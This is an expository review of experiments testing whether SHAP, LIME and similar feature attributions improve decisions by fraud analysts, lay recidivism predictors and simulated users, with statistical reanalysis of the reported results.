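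Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone. The paper's abstract says that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score, but only the body mentions that the improvement was not statistically significant. The 2024 version of the follow-up by Amarasinghe and colleagues describes the gain as significant, although several people worked on both papers.

Explanations could still be useful, because Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points and could easily have missed a real gain of eight. If we treat the decisions as independent, a rough 95% interval for SHAP's advantage over the score alone runs from about zero to 18 points.

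The low recall is perhaps the strangest result in the table, because these experienced professionals let through roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the frauds. Most likely they were approving orders at about their usual rate. That is sensible in daily work, where most of the orders they review are legitimate, but it misses many frauds in a sample with 50% fraud.

The same willingness to approve helps to explain the consensus figure of −0.02. With the score alone, pairs of analysts agreed on 63.3% of the orders that all three reviewed. But they approved about 77% of orders, and people who approve that often at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%, so kappa is about zero. All three analysts reviewed only about an eighth of the orders, fewer than 40 in each condition, so a few different decisions would have changed these figures a lot. LIME's 0.53 is therefore weak evidence that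 LIME increases agreement among analysts.

After each order shown with an explanation, the analysts answered three questions about it. Their answers about the explanations were most positive for TreeInterpreter, and they were significantly less likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster. On average, they also took longest with LIME. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the features they displayed, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the explainers.

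### A second experiment closer to the real job

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts to review orders they had not seen before, and changed the setup. They kept the natural fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 orders. The analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and the quality of the information in every condition, so their answers with and without explanations can be compared.

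The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One showed features drawn at random from the model's list, and the other showed true but irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp, the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the internet address. They assigned red or green at random in both. Analysts should do better with real attributions than with the placebos if the content of the attributions helps them, but the placebos should work as well if any panel helps by making people slow down and think.

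### Percent Dollar Regret

Percent Dollar Regret, the measure of lost revenue that replaced accuracy in this experiment, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the merchant. Missed frauds and wrongly blocked orders count differently. Writing *v* for the value of an order in dollars,

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{honest, blocked}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} (-\alpha)\,v}{\sum_{\text{all honest}} (1+\lambda)\,v}.$$

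The customer's future worth, λ, is set at 3 times the value of the current order. Blocking an honest order has a β = 0.5 chance of losing the sale and a δ = 0.1 chance of losing the customer for good. The revenue from an approved fraud is α = −3 times its value, which accounts for the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues based these values on the merchant's data and on conversations with the analysts, though β is close to a guess.

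An honest $100 order is worth $400 if the analyst approves it. Blocking it loses an average of $80 ($50 + $30). Approving a fraudulent $100 order loses $300, as much as blocking 3.75 honest orders of the same size.

The formula printed in the paper adds α to the losses, but the definition in terms of revenue requires −α, as above. With α = −3, the printed formula would make regret fall whenever an analyst missed a fraud. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula, because the corrected version gives 9.1% for the model-only condition, close to the reported 8.9%, when applied to the reported error rates as if all orders had the same value.

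Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100, three of them fraudulent. The 17 honest orders could bring in $6,800. If the analyst blocks two honest orders and misses one fraud, the loss is $160 + $300 = $460, or 6.8% of that amount. If the analyst approves all 20 orders, the three missed frauds lose $900, or 13.2%. Both strategies make three mistakes, for 85% accuracy, but approving every order costs the merchant about twice as much.

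### What the score and the explanations did

The second-to-last column in the table below is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Someone who approves everything or guesses scores zero.

| Condition | Regret (%) | Seconds per order | Accuracy (%) | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | Difference (points) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 | 5.9 |
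| Model-only | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 37.3 | 2.2 |
| SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 27.8 | 3.2 |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 2.8 |
| LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| Random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 1.6 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) and cut the average time by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001). Regret hardly changed, because analysts caught the same share of frauds as before and improved only by blocking fewer legitimate orders, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud.

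Fewer escalations accounted for most of the time saved. Amarasinghe and colleagues treat an escalated order as correctly decided but add ten minutes to its time. The data-only condition had an escalation rate of 5.9%, so this penalty adds about 35 seconds to its average, compared with 13 seconds in the model-only condition. Without the penalty, the averages would be roughly 44 and 38 seconds, so the model score saved analysts about six seconds of their own review time per order.

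Compared with the score alone, none of the explainers significantly changed regret, accuracy, either error rate or the rate of escalation. SHAP added about 16 seconds per order (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter about 14 (p = 0.03). Without the escalation penalty, analysts took about 48 or 49 seconds with these two, longer than with the data alone, because the explanations gave them more to read without letting them skip anything else.

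Their confidence still rose. Analysts gave the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of orders with the data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, the share was 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. They also more often felt that they had enough information. But they didn't escalate fewer orders, which suggests that the added confidence didn't affect their work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later also found higher confidence with no change in accuracy in a larger group that included professional analysts.

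Accuracy is a poor guide to these results. Approving every order would have been about 85% accurate, and the analysts scored below that in every condition. LIME has both the highest accuracy in the table and the highest regret. Analysts using LIME blocked few honest orders, which raised their accuracy because honest orders make up 85% of the sample, but they missed more frauds than they had with the score alone.

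The difference between the two rates is 37.3 points with the score alone and about 28 to 31 with the three explainers. This does not establish that attributions impair discrimination, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The 11-point gap in frauds caught between the score-alone and SHAP conditions has a standard error of about eight points. Part of that gap may also reflect a greater willingness to approve transactions. On d', which allows for such a shift, LIME (1.12) is close to the score alone (1.16).

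### The placebo panels

Regret and accuracy were similar with the two placebos and with the real explanations. When shown a placebo, the analysts were less confident than with real attributions. They also rated the information as worse than when they had the data alone, even though they still had all of that data and the score. But this suspicion did not lead them to escalate more orders. The panel of irrelevant facts slowed them about as much as a real explanation did.

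The real attributions did not help the analysts, so the placebos could not show whether a benefit came from the attributions' content. The attributions may have held nothing useful about these orders, or the analysts may have largely ignored every panel. The second possibility fits the sequence of the experiment, because SHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw and the placebos came last, by which time they could have learned to skip the panel. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer this as a reason why the analysts took longer with SHAP than with random features.

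### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their more realistic design. Analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent, and accuracy means something different at each fraud rate. This explanation is plausible, but recalculating accuracy from each experiment's error rates at the other's fraud rate would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change in fraud rate alone.

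| Condition | First experiment, 50% fraud (reported) | First experiment, recalculated for 15% | Second experiment, 15% fraud (reported) | Second experiment, recalculated for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 65.0% |
| Model-only | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 65.4% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 64.2% |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 63.9% |

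At a 15% fraud rate, the analysts' accuracy with the data only is almost the same in the experiments, and their accuracy with each explainer differs by no more than three points. Nearly all the difference is in the model-only condition, where the gap is ten points. The apparent benefit of explanations in the first experiment therefore depends heavily on its low model-only accuracy, which was measured on 200 orders. Chance could explain much of that low result. The unusual fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts used the score, and a recalculation with fixed error rates can't account for that.

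The last two columns show how much the fraud rate can affect a conclusion. In the second experiment, the explainers are within about a point of the score alone at a 15% fraud rate. At 50%, the same error rates would put them three to five points behind, and a researcher might well have reported that explanations do harm.

The relative costs of errors also affect the comparison. LIME would look better if blocking an honest order cost as much as missing a fraud, because analysts using LIME blocked the fewest honest orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret for many combinations of their parameters and found no significant difference between conditions in any of them. Their guesses at the parameters are therefore unlikely to have hidden a clear effect, though regret is noisy because a few expensive orders can change it considerably.

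### Three analysts, in a fixed order

The three participants were all the analysts available for this work. In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used regression to adjust for differences between analysts and for order value, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter still slowed decisions by about 16 and 14 seconds, respectively. The adjustment guards against one slow analyst skewing the result by reviewing more of the explained orders, but the result may not hold for other analysts.

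The researchers randomised which orders went into each condition, but both experiments ran in the same sequence of data, score and explanations. The effect of the display therefore can't be separated from changes over time, such as practice or boredom. Practice probably didn't cause the slowdown, because people usually get faster as they go. Drift in the rate at which analysts declined orders is harder to rule out. The rate fell from 22.4% with the data only to 17.0% with the score, and then to between 12% and 16% with the explanation panels, whether the panels were real or not. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME significantly lowered the decline rate compared with the score alone, but analysts growing more lenient over time could have produced the same pattern.

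The analysts also had little time with each display and received no feedback on their decisions. At work, they learn how they are doing overall and which orders they got wrong. With months of such feedback, they might learn which attributions often accompany the model's mistakes, but neither experiment tested this.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two members of the research team, conclude broadly that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". They cite this experiment, another on matching papers with reviewers, and work with simulated users that had similar results for fraud. A narrower conclusion seems safer for the fraud analysts. Showing the six largest attributions beside a score did not measurably improve decisions about one merchant's borderline orders, and two of the three methods made those decisions slower.

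### What analysts wanted from an explanation

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features matched up with past decisions, so that they could build trust over time. They also wanted the explanation to direct them to the relevant details by changing the screen itself, instead of adding another panel. Both requests make sense for someone with about a minute per order. When the panel highlights a distant shipping address, the analyst still has to judge from memory how often such orders turn out to be fraud.

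Analysts looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on money, had a similar complaint. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that at first showed them a chart of ten SHAP values beside each score. They found the chart slow to interpret, partly because they had to know how the developers had defined each feature. The developers then used a language model to turn the values into short written summaries, which might mention a spike in incoming money relative to the account's usual level. Analysts said the summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look. Nobody measured whether they were right more often, so this only shows that analysts found the summaries convenient. The merchant's analysts already had plain-language feature descriptions and did not perform better as a result.

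At some banks, investigators never see the model. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), an interview study on anti-money-laundering work, staff describe a model that closes some alerts automatically while investigators handle the rest. Investigators write a comment saying why they closed an alert, but the model leaves only a score, which is not enough for an auditor or for a colleague who has to return to the alert in a later investigation. An explanation could be valuable there as a record, even if it never improved a decision.

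### Telling true alerts from false ones

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), a collaboration with the Dutch bank Rabobank, tested whether people could spot a model's mistakes in a task inspired by this kind of work. Participants saw only cases that the model had classified as positive and were asked which of these alerts were correct. Most participants were students and the data had nothing to do with fraud, so the experiment reproduces the form of the analysts' task without their expertise.

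In the first part, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts from the Adult income data, each first with the model's confidence score and then again with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 59% before and 61% after. The difference was not significant, and a further test showed that it was smaller than five points in either direction, which is stronger evidence against a sizeable effect than a non-significant result alone. The design somewhat favours a null result, because people tend to stick with an answer they have just given.

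The second part avoided this problem by showing each participant a case only once, with or without SHAP. Fifty-seven people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

The explanations did affect what participants thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants who saw no SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. In written reflections after the first part, students described mentally raising or lowering the model's confidence when an attribution seemed counterintuitive. This is roughly how attributions are meant to be used, but participants were still about as likely as before to mistake a false alert for a true one.

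## Whether the content of the attributions matters

The students who brought up a pupil's absences after seeing a large SHAP value were responding to the content of the attribution, but other reactions may come from just seeing a panel. For another pupil in the same experiment by Weerts and colleagues, paid maths classes had a SHAP value of only −0.01, while the largest values in the data were around 0.1. Of the 16 participants who saw this value, 4 mentioned the classes, compared with 1 of the 28 who didn't see it. These counts are small, but they suggest that listing a feature can be enough to make people consider it.

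Weerts and colleagues also expected SHAP to help more when it matched people's intuitions. They had 20 students judge beforehand how each feature should affect the prediction, and compared the answers with the SHAP values. They found no sign of this effect, though the estimate was very imprecise. In the reflections on the income task, participants cited the model's confidence score more often than the SHAP values, so the attributions may have been a secondary consideration.

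The placebo panels in the second fraud experiment couldn't show whether the content of the attributions matters, because the real attributions hadn't helped either. Another way to test this is to keep the display the same and change how the attributions are calculated.

### Eight versions of SHAP on one screen

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this with 37 participants and five datasets: health risks in pregnancy, German credit applications, home-equity credit lines, Adult income, and card payments from a real fraud system. Participants saw the data for each case, a model's score and, except in a control condition, the four largest attributions. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although 25 already knew about Shapley values. The participants completed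 3,735 reviews, about 100 each.

The eight versions differ in how they fill in the features that the calculation treats as unknown. A neural network approximated all of them, so that differences between software packages wouldn't be mistaken for differences between definitions. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one.

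Raw averages could mislead here, because some participants are better at the task and some cases are harder. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a regression in which related observations, such as one person's reviews, can have their own baseline. They also adjusted for the dataset, the model's uncertainty, the error in its score and the participant's experience. In simplified form,

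$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{version}} + \text{adjustments} + u,$$

where *p* is the probability of a correct decision and *u* is the baseline shift for a group of related observations. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, and *e* raised to the power β is the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the control condition. If a participant would report strong confidence in 40% of cases without an explanation, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises them to 1.05, which corresponds to 51% of cases.

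| Version | How it fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Sets them to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Mean baseline | Sets them to the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Uniform | Draws evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Marginal | Copies them together from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
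| Joint-marginal | Draws each one separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Conditional | Draws from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Counterfactual | Uses altered cases that reach a target prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Filtered conditional | Draws from cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

The times are ratios to the control condition, so 1.16 means 16% longer. The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation, since the control condition had no explanation to rate.

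### Accuracy, confidence and clarity

None of the versions reliably changed accuracy, but the experiment can't rule out moderate effects. For the joint-marginal version, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from about 71% to 84%. The evidence about professionals is even weaker, because the analysis pools five of them with 32 other people.

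Confidence rose clearly with the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions. The filtered conditional result is borderline, and chance could explain the smaller increases for the other four. Even so, the first three may not all differ from the rest. The conditional and uniform versions probably affect confidence differently, but the gap between the mean baseline (1.49) and the zero baseline (1.20) could easily be noise.

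Participants plainly noticed the content, since their clarity ratings varied widely even though the rest of the screen stayed the same. They found the joint-marginal version clearest and the zero-baseline version most confusing. The zero-baseline and uniform versions, both rated confusing, also slowed them down. Confidence didn't closely follow clarity. The joint-marginal version had only a small and uncertain effect on confidence, while the filtered conditional version may have made people more confident even though they found it confusing.

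Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. Confident reviewers may indeed stop looking for errors, but the researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong predictions, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance. Participants may have made much the same decisions and felt more confident in them.

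The adjustments give a more direct reason for concern. As the model's score moved further from the true outcome, the odds of a correct decision fell steeply (an odds ratio of 0.19 per unit of error), while the odds of higher confidence fell much less (0.80). Participants therefore had little sense of when they were wrong. The analysis covers reviews with and without explanations, and some of the cases the model got wrong would probably have misled people even without a score.

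### Why offline metrics didn't predict people's reactions

Developers usually compare attribution methods with metrics that need no human participants. Sparsity measures how concentrated the attributions are on a few features. Faithfulness tests remove features in order of attributed importance and measure how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain, or put them back and measure how quickly the predictions become certain again. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used such metrics to predict the clarity and confidence ratings for individual cases. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with either rating, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

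On average, participants found the zero baseline and the filtered conditional version the least clear, even though the zero baseline did best when features were removed and the filtered conditional version did best when they were put back.

One likely reason is that reviewers can't see inside the model to tell whether an explanation is faithful. They can only check whether the attributions make sense given what they know about loans or fraud. A faithful explanation may well look confusing if the model uses features in odd ways.

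The fixed display also hides much of what sparsity measures. The fraud data has 54 features, but participants saw only four bars, whether the other 50 attributions were zero or just small. With a very sparse explanation, those four might be one long bar and three short ones, which gives a reviewer less to support a decision. Participants' confidence also depended heavily on how uncertain the model was about the case, which the choice of attribution method can't change.

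Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 explanations. Only one of seven metrics correlated with overall rated quality, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). People preferred explanations with fewer changes for predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, but more varied changes for predictions about obesity. There may be no single metric that works for every dataset.

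### Random weights as a placebo

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested SHAP against a placebo in a different task, choosing the better of two models. Each of 796 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared ten pairs of explanations for models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the correct choice because it did better on the New York listings used to test both models.

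For each pair, participants saw the models' predictions for one listing, the size of their errors and a bar chart of feature weights. Depending on the group, the weights were SHAP values, the coefficients of a linear model (ridge or lasso), or random numbers. Some groups saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with 27.

| Weights shown | Correct overall (%) | Correct, 19 features (%) | Correct, extra features (%) |
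|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6 | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Random | 54.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Lasso | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Ridge | 50.9 | 55.1 | 46.7 |

Dinu and colleagues suggest that people given random weights did better than chance by choosing the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned them not to rely on it. That strategy is right for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with the extra features, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' scores. With the extra features, the ridge coefficients may even have distracted people from the displayed error, since the group that saw them scored 13.5 points below the placebo group.

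SHAP beat the placebo by about seven points overall, which is some evidence that its content helped. But the models behind the SHAP charts also differed more in quality. With the extra features, their accuracy scores on the New York listings were 0.65 and 0.29, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge models. A bigger difference is presumably easier to spot, whatever the explanation. With 19 features, the two ridge models were practically tied (0.448 and 0.440), so there was little difference to spot. The experiment also doesn't show whether SHAP would help someone judge a single prediction.

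### Simulated fraud analysts

Experiments with people are expensive, so it would be useful to screen explanations beforehand. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with a simulated user, a machine-learning model trained to predict the correct answer from everything a participant would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, it may contain little that people can use. In three tasks, including predicting another model's output, they found that when simulated users did much better with one explanation than another, people did too.

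Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on the second experiment with the merchant's fraud analysts in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. For each condition, they trained a random forest on 1,000 orders and tested it on 500 others. For the three explainers, those 500 were the orders the analysts had reviewed. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost, so lower is better.

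| Condition | Fraud model alone (%) | Simulated users (%) | Analysts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| SHAP | 10.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| LIME | 16.4 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

No explainer significantly beat the score alone for the simulated users or for the analysts. Martin and colleagues correctly conclude that the simulation matched the human result, but the match is weak evidence. The 90% interval for the simulated users with the score alone runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the simulation would have been unlikely to detect a difference of any realistic size. The estimates also differ in direction, since the simulated users lost less with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and the analysts lost more.

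Some of these differences arise because the orders varied between conditions. The fraud model alone lost 16.4% on the LIME orders and 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter orders, so the LIME set was probably harder. This may partly explain LIME's poor result with the analysts.

On individual orders, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud score alone did. Martin and colleagues accept that the method can't replace experiments with people, who have outside knowledge and too little time to examine everything on the screen.

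Attributions might also save time by replacing most of the order screen with a few well-chosen features, though nobody has tested this with analysts. When Martin and colleagues hid the order details in the simulation and left only the score and the explanation, the loss with TreeInterpreter barely changed (7.2%), while the loss with LIME rose to 15.2%.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two language models in place of people to assess forecasts of household energy use, with and without written summaries of SHAP values. The summaries didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Reported confidence rose, but a placebo text had much the same effect, so Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise to the presence of text. It is hard to know what this implies for people, since a language model's confidence rating may have little to do with how sure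 a person would feel.

### What a better attribution method can change

More accurate explanations can help people understand a model, at least when they have no other information to rely on. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, with a heatmap meant to mark the part of each chart that determined its class. After practising with feedback, participants predicted the class of new charts. They were right 69% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time when the heatmap overlapped the correct region by 85%, 70% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, so people may not notice when an explanation is poor.

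The best kind of attribution also depends on the question. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that faithful attributions helped people predict a model's output and detect its use of a forbidden feature. People were better at working out how the output would respond to a changed input when the attributions stayed similar for similar cases. An auditor checking whether a loan model uses gender therefore has good reason to look for the most faithful method.

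These are all questions about the model, whereas a fraud analyst has to decide about an order. An attribution is a calculation from the order and the model, so it adds no new facts about the order. A more faithful one could still direct the analyst to something the model has misread, but neither the fraud experiments nor the comparison of eight versions found that one method led to measurably better decisions than another. (Deliberately altering the attributions is a more drastic change than switching between established methods.)

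A company choosing a version of SHAP for its reviewers can still try to avoid confusing them, slowing them down or making them more confident without good reason. Of the eight versions, the joint-marginal one comes closest, because it had the highest clarity rating and no clear effect on confidence or median review time. The company shouldn't count on more correct decisions from switching to it.

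## Lay participants predicting recidivism

Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online to judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again, whereas the fraud experiments had only the merchant's three analysts. Recidivism experiments can therefore detect smaller effects, although their participants know much less about the task than the analysts knew about fraud.

### Why recidivism became a standard test

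Besides COMPAS, researchers often use a US Department of Justice dataset on felony defendants from 40 large counties. For people released before trial, it records whether they were arrested again or missed a court date. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) used 47,141 of these cases, and at least one of these events occurred in 29.8% of them. Participants predict violations of pretrial release with this dataset and reoffending within two years with COMPAS, but they see much the same facts in both tasks.

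Neither models nor laypeople predict recidivism well. Alufaisan and colleagues tested both on samples in which guessing would be right half the time, as did Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. The models were right about 65% to 69% of the time and unaided laypeople about 60% to 64%. People can therefore become slightly more accurate by following the model, and could become much more accurate by spotting its mistakes.

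Liu and colleagues also distinguish this kind of task from tasks like judging whether a beer review is positive. People are the authority on what a review means, so they can often see when a model has misclassified it. Whether a defendant misses a court date depends on later events, so an attribution that looks wrong to a person may reflect either a model error or a real pattern the person doesn't know about.

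### Risk scores with a list of reasons

In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance of a violation or a default, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The pretrial model used five features and was about as accurate as the tools US courts use.

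One group saw only the profile, and another also saw the model's estimate. A third group saw both, plus a list of the features that had notably raised the estimate and a list of those that had notably lowered it. Green and Chen derived these lists from each feature's effect on the model's output, so the lists were feature attributions with the small ones left out and the sizes removed. They used neither SHAP nor LIME, but the lists gave participants much of the information in a SHAP bar chart.

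Each estimate earned a score of

$$1 - (\text{estimate} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 for a violation or default and 0 otherwise. Participants could expect to earn most by giving their honest estimate. The last row of the table is a calculation from the share of bad outcomes among the cases, 32.3% for defendants and 26.0% for loans.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
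| Profile and model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The model's estimate helped participants, but adding the list of reasons made no significant difference to their predictions about defendants or loans. Participants in every condition did worse than the model alone.

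The last row shows that someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have scored slightly higher than the average participant who saw the model's estimate. Much of the gain from seeing the estimate may have come from people giving fewer extreme answers.

After participants saw the outcome of the first case, they gave many more answers of 0%, presumably because every outcome was either yes or no. For defendants, the share of answers that matched the model's fell from 43% on the first case to about 26% on the rest. Feedback alone may therefore not teach reviewers when to trust a model, although 40 cases in one sitting are very different from months of feedback at work.

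Green and Chen also tested whether participants gave the model more weight on cases where its estimate scored well. They ran ten tests, one for each of the five conditions with a model in each of the two settings. The only positive result was for loans with explanations (p = 0.006). This was the experiment's most encouraging result for explanations, but it narrowly misses the 0.005 threshold that a standard correction for ten tests would require. For defendants, participants who saw explanations gave the model less weight when its estimate scored well, as did those who saw the estimate alone.

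This test is hard because even the best possible estimate can score badly. For example, a 30% estimated risk of noncompliance scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not. Participants could not have learned from any explanation which would happen.

### Yes-or-no answers with anchor rules

Alufaisan and colleagues gave people a simpler choice between two outcomes. Each participant judged 50 cases from either the COMPAS or the Census income dataset, with no help, a prediction, or a prediction and an anchor rule. Each combination of dataset and condition had 50 participants. The income predictions helped, but the anchor rules added no significant gain (p = 0.28).

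On COMPAS, accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the three conditions (all p > 0.75), so even showing the prediction alone made no clear difference. Participants would have gained about five points by copying the model's predictions. The lack of a difference may be because the data include COMPAS's own risk score, which would have given even the unaided group an algorithm's risk estimate. A small benefit is still possible, because with groups of 50 and accuracy varying this much from person to person, a difference of up to about four points could easily arise by chance.

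Only 14 of the 200 participants who saw predictions were more accurate than the model on the same 50 cases.

| Participants more accurate than their model | Prediction only | Prediction and anchor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| COMPAS | 10 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

On COMPAS, fewer people beat the model when they had the rules. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14, so this is only weak evidence that the rules hindered people. Whether someone beats the model over just 50 cases also depends partly on luck.

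Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, which Alufaisan and colleagues interpret as some ability to recognise the model's mistakes. But ordinary skill at the task would produce the same pattern. The anchor rules did not change how often participants followed the model or how confident they felt, whereas the fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations.

In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, 34 of the 100 participants who saw rules mentioned using the AI when they wrote about their strategies, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. But participants who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as those who didn't.

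Some participants may hardly have read the rules, since adding them did not noticeably increase decision time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a team designed its experiments assuming that people would read every explanation in detail, then found from its data that they had not. More careful reading might not have helped much on COMPAS, where slower participants were no more accurate than faster ones. On the income task, slower participants were more accurate, by about one percentage point for each extra second.

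Alufaisan and colleagues found that participants tended to be more accurate on the cases where they felt more confident (a correlation of 0.48). Green and Chen asked about confidence once, at the end, and found that more confident participants were no more accurate than others, and were less accurate in two loan conditions. These findings are compatible, because a person may sense which cases are easy without knowing how well they do compared with other people.

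### Whether it helps to know the subject

The most favourable result for attributions comes from *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. Wang and Yin asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

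Participants judged 32 cases, some of which the model was confident about and some not. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then answered again. A control group saw no explanation, and the other groups saw one of four kinds:

- feature importance, which ranks how much the model relies on each feature;
- feature contribution, which is an attribution for the case at hand;
- nearest neighbours, which are similar past cases;
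- counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by three criteria: whether they improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when it was uncertain, and helped them trust it when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) extended their work to a more complex model. Many of the explanations met none of the criteria on the unfamiliar task, but feature contributions met more of them on the familiar one, even with the complex model.

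An explanation can meet more of the criteria without improving people's decisions. Someone may learn that a model puts a lot of weight on prior offences and still be unable to tell which of its predictions are wrong. Noticing that the model is uncertain helps only if the person has a better basis for deciding. Only the trust criterion concerns decisions directly, and appropriate trust, like accuracy, can rise because people reject fewer correct predictions, even if they reject no more incorrect ones.

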